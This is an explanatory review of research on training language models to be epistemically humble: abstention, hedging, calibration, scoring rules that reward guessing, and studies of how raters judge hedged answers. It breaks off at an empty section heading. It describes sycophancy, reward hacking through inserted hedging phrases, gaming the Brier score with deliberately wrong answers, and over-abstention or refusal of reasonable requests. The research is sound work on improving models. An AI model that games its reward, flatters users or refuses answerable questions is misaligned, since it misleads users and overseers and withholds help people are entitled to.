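# Training language models to be epistemically humble, and what it costs in helpfulness

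## What epistemic humility, deference and helpfulness mean for a language model

Language models are programs that learn from very large collections of text how to continue a piece of writing, and developers then train them further to work as assistants. People want answers from these assistants, and they also want to know when an answer is a guess. An epistemically humble model behaves in a way that matches the limits of what it knows: it admits ignorance, states doubt when it is uncertain, and otherwise asserts plainly. The definition includes plain assertion because users can't tell which answers are reliable if a model qualifies all of them, just as they can't if it qualifies none. The idea of a classifier that may decline to answer is older than language models, and *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to work by Chow in 1970, which weighed the penalty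 for errors against the penalty for declining.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. The table below compares one of those dates with four hypothetical replies to the same question.

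| Kind of response | Example |
|---|---|
| Confident wrong answer | "3 July." |
| Hedged answer | "I think it is in autumn, but I am not sure of the day." |
| Abstention | "I don't know." |
| Hedging with no answer inside | "Sources can differ on personal details, so several dates are possible and it may be worth checking." |
| Agreement with a user who guessed 12 March | "Yes, 12 March is right." |

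Hedging is giving an answer with words or numbers that mark it as uncertain. "I think it is in autumn" is a hedged answer, and a useful one because it is true and rules out most of the year. Abstention is declining to give an answer. Researchers draw the line in different places. In their survey *Know Your Limits*, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) treat abstention as a spectrum that includes "partial abstention", where a reply declines to answer but then offers a guess. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) lists "I am not sure" as an example of abstention in its grading instructions. Two studies can therefore report different abstention rates for the same behaviour. In what follows, a reply that commits to an answer, however weakly, counts as hedged, and only a reply without an answer counts as an abstention.

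The reply about differing sources sounds like a hedge, but it doesn't answer the question. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, marks a similar reply as a violation. A user asks whether to buy a certain stock, and the assistant says it has no financial licence, mentions goals and risk tolerance, and stops. The document also rejects the flat diagnosis "You have orthostatic hypotension" for a user who gets dizzy on standing up. The approved reply is more cautious and also tells the user more. It names the same condition as the typical cause, mentions other causes, and explains when to see a doctor.

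Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that turn out right. It can only be measured over many answers, so no single reply in the table can show it. If a model says it is "70 per cent sure" of each of a hundred answers and seventy are right, it is calibrated at that level. Calibration alone does not amount to humility, as DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar*. In the paper's example, a model has an internal confidence of 70 per cent on each of fifty trivia questions and gets thirty-five right, so its confidence matches its accuracy. But it words every reply as "The answer is X", so the reader gets fifty unqualified assertions, fifteen of them false, with no sign that the model was unsure.

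### Deference to opinions and deference to decisions

A model defers to the user's opinion when it shifts what it presents as true towards what the user seems to believe, as when it agrees that the birthday is 12 March. Most of the literature calls this sycophancy, but authors disagree about how much has to go wrong before the label applies. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, such as 18 − 12 when a user claims that the result is 5. This definition excludes the birthday reply, since the model didn't know the right answer. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) requires no factual error, only that affirming the user compromises independent judgement. The stricter definition suits experiments because it separates deference from ignorance, but it leaves out the questions on which a model has the least knowledge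 of its own to weigh against a user's guess.

A model can have good reason to change its answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, treat sycophancy as part of a wider process in which models revise answers in light of new information. They judge a revision by the support available at the time, whether or not the new answer is correct. A user who quotes a reference book gives the model a much better reason to revise than one who merely insists.

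Deference to the user's decision means leaving a consequential choice to the user. When a user asks whether to break up with a partner, the reply that OpenAI approves begins "Only you can decide what's right for you". *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests this behaviour with simulated users who ask the model to make an important life decision and say they will act on the reply. In early trials, models handed the decision back so consistently that the researchers added reasons for the model to decide, such as the user's stress.

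The same benchmark rewards correcting misinformation that the user has not asked about, so an assistant can score well by deferring to the user on the choice but not on the facts. This is consistent, because a person has authority over whether to quit a job but not over whether the pension rules changed last year.

Deference becomes a problem when a model leaves the user to decide something that is not a matter of choice. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists "unwarranted deference" as a form of sycophancy, in which the model avoids taking a stance by leaving the matter to the user's judgement when it should engage critically. It also lists certainty matching, in which the model raises or lowers its expressed confidence to match the user's. A hedge can therefore be sycophantic, and counting hedging words will not reveal which hedges are.

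AI safety researchers also use "deference" for a model's acceptance of oversight by its developer or by the operator who deploys it. OpenAI, for instance, wants its models to obey a "chain of command", made up of the Model Spec and any relevant instructions from the company, developers and users, even when some people would object to the outcome. A model could accept such oversight completely and still make up an answer when it doesn't know someone's birthday. From here on, "deference" means deference to users' opinions and decisions.

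### Answering when ignorant and abstaining when able

Setting what a model knows against what it does gives four cells. The letters stand for the number of questions in each.

| | Model answers | Model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows the answer | Correct answer (A) | Over-abstention (B) |
| Model does not know the answer | Answering when ignorant (C) | Warranted abstention (D) |

The confident wrong birthday belongs in cell C. Over-abstention, in cell B, means abstaining on questions the model would have answered correctly. It is the harder error to notice, because the missing answer leaves no trace in the conversation. Leaving lucky guesses aside, three quantities follow from the table:

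- Coverage, the share of questions the model answers at all, is (A + C) / (A + B + C + D).
- Selective accuracy, which counts only the questions the model chose to answer, is A / (A + C).
- The rate of over-abstention is B / (A + B).

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the Kalai paper for general readers, gives results for two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52 per cent of the questions, answered 22 per cent correctly and got 26 per cent wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1 per cent, answered 24 per cent correctly and got 75 per cent wrong. The newer model's coverage was therefore 48 per cent, compared with 99 per cent for o4-mini, and its selective accuracy was about 46 per cent, compared with 24 per cent. We can't tell from these figures how much of the newer model's abstention was over-abstention, because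 they don't include the answers it would have given to the questions it skipped.

Filling in the table requires a test of what a model knows, which nobody can yet measure directly. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) roughly count a model as knowing an answer if it produces it. They label a reply "idk" if it contains a phrase such as "I'm not familiar with", correct if it contains the reference answer, and wrong otherwise. Then they compare the model before and after training. Their prudence score rises when the trained model abstains on questions that the earlier version could not answer, and their over-conservativeness score rises when it refuses questions that the earlier version got right. This test of knowledge is crude, because some correct answers are luck and a model may get the same question right on only one attempt in three. When a model's knowledge is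 partial, a hedged answer fits better than either column of the table.

The same model can decline questions it could have answered and confidently answer questions that have no answer. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) cites work by Feng and colleagues in which models with RLHF training (explained below) did both. A high abstention rate also doesn't show that a model abstains on the right questions. A model that always outputs "I don't know" never gives a wrong answer, but it is useless. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about concepts that do not exist. The three models that abstained most on these also tended to abstain more on real concepts, so some of their abstentions may reflect a general tendency to decline.

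### Where humility can enter or get lost in training

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example prompts and responses, making those responses more probable. The model learns by imitating the examples, so they have to show humility. Researchers typically test the model on the training questions first and make "I don't know" the target response to those it fails to answer correctly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* that these labels describe only one version of the model and go out of date as training changes what it can answer. Ordinary examples can also raise the risk of hallucination, the confident production of falsehoods. Wen and colleagues cite several studies in which this happened after fine-tuning on material absent from the original training text. A plausible reason is that such examples teach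 the model to assert things it has no basis for.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores a response by how well people would like it, and then train the language model to raise that score. This process encourages humility to the extent that raters reward it. DeVilling holds that raters penalise admissions of ignorance and that RLHF therefore produces fluent overconfidence. DeVilling did not measure raters' choices, so this claim is best read as a hypothesis. On deference to opinions, Shapira and colleagues cite measurements showing that both people and preference models give higher ratings to responses that affirm the user. Training on comparisons can also encourage restraint. Wen and colleagues describe experiments that used a related method,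 direct preference optimisation, to encourage models to answer what they know and refuse what they do not, in order to correct the over-abstention that fine-tuning had caused.

Constitutional training replaces some or all of the human raters with a model that judges or revises responses according to principles written by developers. SALMON, one system in the survey by Wen and colleagues, has a reward model that scores responses against principles its developers can rewrite. Developers can therefore ask for humility explicitly, for example with a principle that ranks stating doubt above making up an answer. The judging model is the weak point because, although it can easily recognise the language of doubt, it can't tell whether the doubt is warranted without an estimate of how reliable the answering model is on that question.

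In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the reward comes from comparing the model's answer with a known correct one, and the effect on humility depends on the reward for abstaining. Zhang and colleagues train some models with +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, so a guess never gets a lower reward than an abstention. TruthRL, one of the methods they compare, gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, so abstaining has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right is below 50%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) makes the reward for "I don't know" adjustable.

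Developers can also base a model's reward on its stated confidence, using a proper scoring rule. This is a score whose expected value is highest when the stated confidence equals the true probability that the answer is right. The standard example is the Brier score, which sets a penalty equal to the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model is right 60 per cent of the time, its average penalty is 0.24 when it states 60 per cent and 0.40 when it states 100 per cent.

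Each of these rewards only approximates what the developer wants, so training can lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score through behaviour that lacks the quality the score is meant to measure. For example, if a reward model gives extra points for "I may be wrong", the language model can learn to add the phrase even to answers that are not in doubt.

### Three measures of helpfulness

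Helpfulness is how well a response serves the person's task. Researchers measure it by rater preference, the number of correct answers given, or the quality of the decision the person then makes.

Preference ratings reflect clarity, tone and completeness, which matter to anyone with a real task, but they also reflect people's liking for agreement. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports earlier findings that participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. Sturgeon and colleagues consider "thumbs-up" preferences insufficient to ensure safety and benefit, but concede that an experienced user may reasonably prefer an immediate answer based on assumptions to a clarifying question.

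Counting correct answers is more objective, but every such count assigns a value to abstention, usually implicitly. Overall accuracy treats an abstention as an error, while the hallucination rate treats it as a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the effect with two imaginary models. The first answers 5 per cent of questions and gets 99 per cent of those right. The second answers 80 per cent and gets 90 per cent of those right. Out of 10,000 questions, the first gives 495 correct answers and 5 wrong ones, while the second gives 7,200 correct and 800 wrong. Neither total shows which model is better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, since the second might also reach 99 per cent if it kept only its most confident 5 per cent.

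The quality of the person's decision depends on how much harm the errors do. If the user acts on every answer, and a wrong answer does more than about 8.4 times as much harm as a right one does good, the cautious model in this example serves that user better, even though it gives 6,705 fewer correct answers. The bolder model is clearly better for trivia but may not be for drug doses. This measure is the closest to what "helpful" ordinarily means, but it takes the most work because someone has to observe what people do after reading the reply.

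The birthday question shows how much the measures can disagree. Suppose training changes a model's answer from "3 July", which is wrong, to "I don't know". A rater who cannot check the date may well prefer "3 July", so humility would appear to make the model less helpful. The number of correct answers would stay the same, since neither reply is correct. Someone who wanted to send a birthday card would be better off, because "I don't know" would prompt them to look up the date.

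## Theory: when saying "I don't know" costs something

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for any other reply. Under this scoring, a model that answers "I don't know" to the birthday question always gets zero. A model that picks a date at random also gets zero when it is wrong, but it will be right about once in 365 attempts, so it earns 1/365 of a point on average.

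*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proves that abstaining is never the best reply when wrong answers and abstentions both score zero, whatever the question or the model's beliefs. The proof assumes that there are finitely many plausible replies and that at least one is right. The probabilities the model assigns to each reply being right must therefore add up to at least 1. At least one reply then has some chance of being right, and giving it earns more on average than the zero for abstaining. Web search doesn't change this, because a model still gains by guessing when its search finds nothing. A larger model doesn't change it either, because some questions will always lack a findable answer, such as the birthday of someone who has never made it public.

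### How confident errors arise and survive

The scoring explains why confident errors might survive training. To explain how they arise in the first place, Kalai and colleagues look at pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word of ordinary text. They compare writing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. A pretrained model can act as the judge because it assigns a probability to every statement: it accepts those above a cutoff and rejects the rest. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the judge can't separate the true ones from false ones that look just like them, and a model that can't separate them will also write false ones. The exact result is a lower bound:

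error rate of the writer ≥ 2 × (error rate of the judge) − V/E − δ

The judge's error rate comes from a test that is half valid statements and half random errors. V and E are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. V/E is small for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and their share of the training text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

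In a simplified setting with facts such as birthdays, the share of training facts that appear exactly once is a rough minimum for a pretrained model's error rate on such facts. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once indicates how many others never appear. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, because the text repeats them many times. This minimum holds even if the training text contains no errors and many admissions of ignorance.

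The paper treats a small δ as a weak form of calibration and concludes that a model that never hallucinates must be poorly calibrated. This doesn't conflict with wanting calibrated assistants, because δ concerns the probabilities of texts, not the confidence a model states to a user. A program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it imitates ordinary text very poorly. Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain.

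Developers could also try to change pretraining, for instance by penalising "I don't know" less than a wrong prediction. Santosh Vempala, who co-wrote the paper, told IBM's technology magazine, Think, that this might reduce overall performance, because researchers do not fully understand why the present objective works so well.

Later stages of training do reduce hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, methods and models by their results on benchmarks, the standard tests behind public rankings, and that these results favour guessing. In June 2025 they reviewed ten benchmarks from four prominent rankings. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA (difficult science questions), SWE-bench (faults in real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from dozens of fields). The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies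 to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors, so even there a guess may score higher than "I don't know".

The review is good evidence of how well-known tests treated abstention in mid-2025, but it doesn't measure how much those tests influenced what developers built. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it abstains often and has lower SimpleQA accuracy than the older o4-mini, so a developer can evidently resist the pressure to guess.

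### The threshold for answering

Other scoring rules make abstention worthwhile. Let r be the reward for a right answer, w the reward for a wrong one and a the reward for abstaining, with r greater than w. If the model has a chance q of being right, answering earns qr + (1 − q)w on average. The model should answer when this is more than a, which rearranges to:

q > (a − w) / (r − w)

The right-hand side is the abstention threshold. The table gives it for several scoring rules.

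| Right answer | Abstention | Wrong answer | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | −9 | 90% |

Only the relative sizes of the rewards matter. A penalty of 3 for errors creates the same incentive as paying 0.75 for each abstention, because subtracting 0.75 from every reward in the second scheme and multiplying by 4 gives the first. If a developer wants a threshold of t, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for an abstention, the penalty for an error has to be t/(1 − t). (The 2025 preprint lists a penalty of 2 for a 75 per cent threshold, but its own formula gives 3, as in the *Nature* version.)

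The rule works only as well as the model's estimate of q. Suppose a model estimates that it has an 80 per cent chance of being right when the true figure is 50 per cent. With a penalty of 3, it will answer because its estimate implies an average gain of 0.2 points, but it will lose 1 point on average.

Suppose a model faces 100 questions: 50 that it gets right 90 per cent of the time, 30 that it gets right half the time, and 20 that it gets right 10 per cent of the time. It can tell these groups apart and chooses which to answer.

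| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Selective accuracy | Right-or-wrong score | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 62 | 38 | 62% | 62 | −52 |
| 80, leaving out the 10% group | 60 | 20 | 75% | 60 | 0 |
| 50, the 90% group only | 45 | 5 | 90% | 45 | 30 |

If the model abstains on the hardest 20 questions, it loses 2 right answers and avoids 18 wrong ones. Few users would object to that exchange, yet it lowers the right-or-wrong score. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, the two cautious policies tie at 40 points, because the model has exactly a 50 per cent chance of correctly answering the questions that separate them, so answering them gains nothing on average. A penalty of 3 reverses the whole right-or-wrong ranking.

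The middle row also shows why a target for selective accuracy is weaker than a threshold for each question. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, derive that a model which answers only when its chance of being right exceeds p will have a selective accuracy of at least p. The reverse does not hold. By answering 80 questions, the model reaches a selective accuracy of exactly 75 per cent, but only because its easy questions make up for 30 answers that it should not have given. With the matching penalty of 3, it scores 0, the same as if it had abstained on every question.

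### Moving along the curve and moving the curve

Across the three policies, selective accuracy falls as coverage rises, from 90 per cent at 50 per cent coverage to 75 per cent at 80 per cent coverage and 62 per cent at full coverage. Changing the threshold moves the model along this accuracy-coverage curve, making it more cautious or more forthcoming, but does not change what it knows or how well it can tell which answers are reliable.

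Suppose the model instead abstains on 20 questions picked at random. On average, it then gets 49.6 right and 30.4 wrong. Its coverage is again 80 per cent, but its selective accuracy is still 62 per cent. Abstaining at random loses about 12 right answers, compared with 2 when the model abstained on the hardest group. Yet with a penalty of 3, random abstention raises the score from −52 to about −42, because the average answer loses points. So a better score on a penalised test doesn't by itself show that a model has learned to recognise its ignorance.

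A model that could perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones would be at the other extreme. It could give only the 62 right answers, for a selective accuracy of 100 per cent at a coverage of 62 per cent. At the same coverage, the original model would answer the easy group and 12 of the questions it has a 50 per cent chance of getting right, and about 82 per cent of its answers would be right. Better separation therefore moves the whole curve, although both models would score 62 if they answered everything. Learning more facts also moves the curve, by turning some wrong answers into right ones. To distinguish either improvement from mere caution, a researcher has to compare models at the same coverage or compare their whole curves.

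How far training can move the curve is uncertain. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) conjecture that models may be unable to perfectly separate their true statements from their errors. If so, a model that must either answer or abstain can't avoid losing some valid answers, a loss they call a "utility tax".

In an experiment in the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues ran four models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA and added a simple consistency check. The model answers each question twice, judges whether the two answers are consistent, and abstains if they are not. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the check reduced right answers from 71 to 61 per cent of all questions. It also reduced wrong answers from about 28 to about 9 per cent, as calculated from the paper's scores with and without a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. About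 a third of the answers that the check removed were right, compared with about 72 per cent if the model had abstained at random. The check therefore helps identify unreliable answers, but it lowers the model's score on an accuracy ranking by ten points. The other three models also lost accuracy and made fewer errors.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Hiding the penalty for wrong answers also means that no single model can be best on a test for every purpose, since the right amount of caution depends on the size of the penalty. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question. Under their suggested wording, the model should answer only if it is more than t confident, "since mistakes are penalized t/(1-t) points", while a right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. For a test of pure accuracy, the instruction would be to make a best guess. India's JEE and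 GATE exams have used penalties announced in their instructions, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues also ask the makers of established benchmarks to adopt such instructions, because a separate hallucination test does little to offset the many prominent tests that reward guessing.

A single model could then do well at every threshold by guessing when instructed to guess and abstaining when instructed to be careful. Kalai and colleagues found that, without instructions, GPT-5-mini got 16.0 per cent of SimpleQA right and 20.8 per cent wrong, and abstained on the other 63.2 per cent. The older o4-mini got 20.6 per cent right and 76.8 per cent wrong. When told in the question that only right answers counted, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and got 21.8 per cent right, compared with 20.2 per cent for o4-mini.

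These figures also allow a rough estimate of over-abstention, unlike the results in OpenAI's summary. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered an additional 61.7 per cent of the questions and got another 5.8 per cent of the total right. More than nine in ten of its extra answers were therefore wrong, so most of its abstentions were warranted. But by abstaining, it still missed about a quarter of the questions it could have answered correctly (5.8 out of 21.8). The estimate assumes that the model's other answers were the same both times, and it counts lucky guesses as knowledge.

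The *Nature* paper reports that its consistency check improves scores at every stated penalty, including zero. Abstaining is pointless when there is no penalty, so in that setting the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. Gemini 3 Pro's gain there, from 71 to 73 per cent, comes from having a second attempt rather than from humility. The improvements with a penalty are better evidence for the proposal. With a stated penalty of 1, the same model's score rose from 0.46 to 0.55 points per question.

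One objection is that stated penalties have little effect on whether models answer. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested 11 leading models on school mathematics, medical exam questions and GPQA, with stated penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 for a wrong answer. Even at the highest penalty, the models typically abstained on fewer than 1 per cent of questions and got more than 10 per cent wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 99 per cent. A model that answers everything and gets 10 per cent wrong loses about 9 points per question, while one that never answers scores 0.

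The four models in the *Nature* experiment did abstain more as the stated threshold rose, in every case but one. This difference may come from the questions, since SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, and a model's ignorance of a fact may be easier to recognise than a slip in a calculation. But the increase in abstention was far too small, and with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check. Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that developers have to train models to abstain, and He and colleagues claim to have trained the first single model that follows stated targets. Models' weak response to stated penalties is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to make a deployed model careful with one line of instructions, but less of a problem for the proposed tests, which would expose models that don't adjust to the penalties.

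The choice of penalty is harder to defend. All four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them. If an error really does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, that ranking is correct and people should not rely on these models for such questions. But the ranking means little if someone picked the number for convenience. The *Nature* paper acknowledges that harm depends on context, since inventing the meaning of an acronym matters less than inventing a lift's capacity limit. It also acknowledges that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model could do well on these tests and still be too cautious or not cautious enough in ordinary conversation.

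Better tests may not be enough if developers have other reasons to prefer models that always answer. In an essay for The Conversation, the academic Wei Xing argues that users want confident answers to any question and that working out whether to answer takes extra computation. The consistency check does take more, because it runs the model three times for each question. Xing expects cheaper computing to make such checks more affordable, though they would still take more computation than guessing.

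### When a hedge costs less than an abstention

The scoring rules described so far cover only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and leave out hedged answers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and describe the ideal reply as the most useful one in which the model is at least t confident. With a threshold of 75 per cent, the model might answer "some time in autumn" if a precise date would be a guess.

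Hedging is valuable because it keeps information that an abstention discards. Suppose that, in the example of the 100 questions, a user gains 1 point by acting on a right answer and loses 3 by acting on a wrong one. The user can also check an answer before acting, which loses 0.4 points, and gives up if the model offers no answer. On the 50 easy questions, the user does best to act at once, gaining an average of 0.6 points each, or 30 in total. On the 30 questions where the model has a 50 per cent chance of being right, acting at once would lose an average of 1 point each, and abstaining would gain nothing. If the model gives its answer and adds that it is only half sure, the user can check it, for an average gain of 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 points. Hedging on all 30 therefore gains 3 points more than abstaining. The 10 per cent answers are not worth checking, and a user who ignores them loses only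 the time taken to read them.

The gain disappears if the user overlooks the hedge. Acting on all 30 uncertain answers without checking them would lose 30 points, ten times what checking them would gain. With these numbers, hedging beats abstention only if the user checks more than ten of every eleven hedged answers. The case for hedging therefore depends on how people read hedges and on the model hedging only where it is unsure.

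Yona and colleagues propose defining hallucinations as confident errors, so that a wrong answer with a suitable qualification no longer counts as one. They want the uncertainty a model expresses to match its internal uncertainty. The definition suits readers who take qualifications seriously, but a model could reduce its hallucination rate to zero by hedging every answer. A useful measure must therefore also penalise unnecessary hedging.

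The Brier score, the squared gap between stated confidence and outcome, does this when the model states its confidence as a number. For a stated confidence c and a true chance q of being right, the average penalty is:

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q)

Once the model has chosen an answer, it can't change q(1 − q). The other term is zero when c equals q and positive otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. It would not be proper if the penalty were the gap between confidence and outcome without the square. A model with a 60 per cent chance of being right would then receive an average penalty of 0.48 for stating 60 per cent, but only 0.40 for claiming certainty.

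Applied to the 100 questions, with the model answering all of them, the Brier score separates calibration from insight.

| Confidence the model states | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 100% for every answer | 0.380 |
| 62% for every answer | 0.236 |
| 90%, 50% or 10%, according to the group | 0.138 |

A model that states 62 per cent confidence every time is calibrated if 62 per cent of its answers are right, but its numbers don't help a user decide which answers to check. The model that distinguishes the groups is also calibrated, and it gets a lower penalty because it can tell which answers are more likely to be right. The same ability raises its curve of coverage and accuracy. The Brier score is a flawed training target when used alone, because a model can get a perfect score by deliberately answering wrongly and stating 0 per cent confidence.

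Stating confidence also lets a model defer to the user's decision. If a model abstains below 75 per cent confidence, every user gets the same limit on acceptable risk. If it instead gives the answer with an honest "50 per cent", each user can decide whether to rely on it or check it first.

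## Studies of people: how raters and readers respond to hedged answers

A hedge helps readers only if they act on it, and a model trained with RLHF will keep hedging only if raters do not penalize it. Raters often compare responses to someone else's question, while readers need an answer they can use. A rater can therefore score a response lower for a hedge that would save a reader from a mistake.

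### Raters' choices and reward scores

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, studied both raters and readers. They began by collecting the phrases that language models use to express certainty and doubt. They gave nine GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models from 2023 a set of 284 multiple-choice questions under 49 different prompts. The researchers read the answers, wrote text-matching rules for the phrases they found, and checked random samples of 100 by hand. They repeated this six times, until the rules were more than 90 per cent accurate. The final rules matched 105 hedging phrases, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's", and 76 strengthening phrases, such as "I'm 100% certain it's". Answers with neither kind of phrase were classed as plain.

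The team then tested OpenAssistant's openly released reward model, which was trained on human comparisons. They used it to score 183 question-and-response pairs about capital cities, using 30 of the most common phrases. The table gives the average scores. Its last column comes from a separate experiment, in which 25 people saw only the opening of an answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up later.

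| Wording | Average reward score | How often readers relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.03 | 86% |
| Strengthened | 0.82 | 89% |
| Hedged | −1.86 | 10% |

Strengthening a plain answer lowered its reward model score by 3.2 points and hedging lowered it by 5.9, so the score did not simply rise with confidence. Readers, however, relied on plain and strengthened answers about equally often. Developers usually fit reward models so that the difference between two scores is the log-odds that a rater would choose the higher-scoring response. If this one was fit that way, a rater would choose the plain answer about 360 times for every time they chose the hedged one.

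Human raters behaved very differently. Zhou and colleagues counted the same phrases in the four comparison datasets used to train the reward model, including Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a large collection of crowdworkers' choices between two assistant responses. Hedging phrases appeared in 5.02 per cent of rejected responses and 4.47 per cent of chosen ones. Strengthening phrases were also slightly more common in rejected responses (2.95 per cent against 2.72 per cent). Raters chose hedged responses 9 per cent less often than plain ones and 8 per cent less often than strengthened ones. They also slightly preferred plain responses to strengthened ones. The raters' dislike of hedges was mild, so these results give only weak support to DeVilling's hypothesis that RLHF produces overconfidence because raters penalise admissions of ignorance.

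It isn't clear how such a small difference in the data became such a large one in the reward model. One possible explanation is that a hedge can make up half of a short reply, such as one naming a capital city, while it is only a few words of a typical response that runs to hundreds.

The counts also do not show that raters objected to the doubt itself, because models hedge more when they are wrong. Among the answers that Zhou and colleagues collected, 32 per cent with a hedging phrase were right, compared with 53 per cent with a strengthening phrase. A rater who cared only about correctness would therefore reject more hedged responses. A developer can correct a reward model's scores for a bias against hedging, but must first work out how much of the penalty for hedging is bias.

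The study also compared versions of the GPT and LLaMA-2 models from before and after RLHF. The earlier versions used more hedging than strengthening phrases, and the later ones used more strengthening phrases. That fits the reward scores, although developers also change other things between versions. The models date from 2023 and the preference data is at least as old, so the size of the effect may well be different now.

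### Errors that assertive wording hides

Separating the effect of wording from that of content requires varying the wording on purpose. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) did this with instructions that the raters never saw. One instruction was to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and another was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Five models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers marked errors, a second rated overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated assertiveness. The researchers also checked 300 responses themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share of responses with a factual error, excluding refusals.

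| Instruction to the model | Errors according to crowdworkers | Errors according to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three kinds of response for accuracy in the opposite order to the authors, placing the assertive responses first where the authors placed them last. They reported more than half as many errors as the authors did in the cautious responses, but fewer than a tenth as many in the assertive ones, even though they were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The authors rated only about 60 responses for each instruction and admit that their own ratings are not strictly unbiased, but the gap between their error counts and the crowdworkers' is wide.

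The same experiment gives weaker evidence that raters dislike caution. Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, and the cautious responses got the lowest quality ratings. But the instruction to be cautious changed what the models said as well as how they said it, and refusals rose from 3.5 to 24 per cent. When a user asked how to make sloe gin, one model replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin but could explain how to make regular gin. A rater would be right to mark that reply down, because it doesn't answer the question.

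In an earlier experiment in the same paper, crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error in 900 texts, and other crowdworkers rated the quality of the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating more than any other error, and much more than factual errors did. If those ratings became rewards, an abstention would receive a lower reward than a wrong answer, so under the threshold formula a model should answer every question, however unlikely it is to be right. The comparison between refusing and abstaining is rough, because most refusals like "I can't help you with that" are not admissions of ignorance.

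Raters miss many errors even when checking facts is their whole task. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked 475 crowdworkers with web access to judge single sentences from responses by Google's Gemini models. On a test set of 1,918 sentences, individual judgements agreed with high-quality reference labels 75.1 per cent of the time, and majority votes 80.6 per cent. Someone comparing two long responses for overall quality has a harder job and less reason to look anything up. Training on such ratings can make a model's wrong answers more convincing without making them less frequent.

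### Agreement with the user

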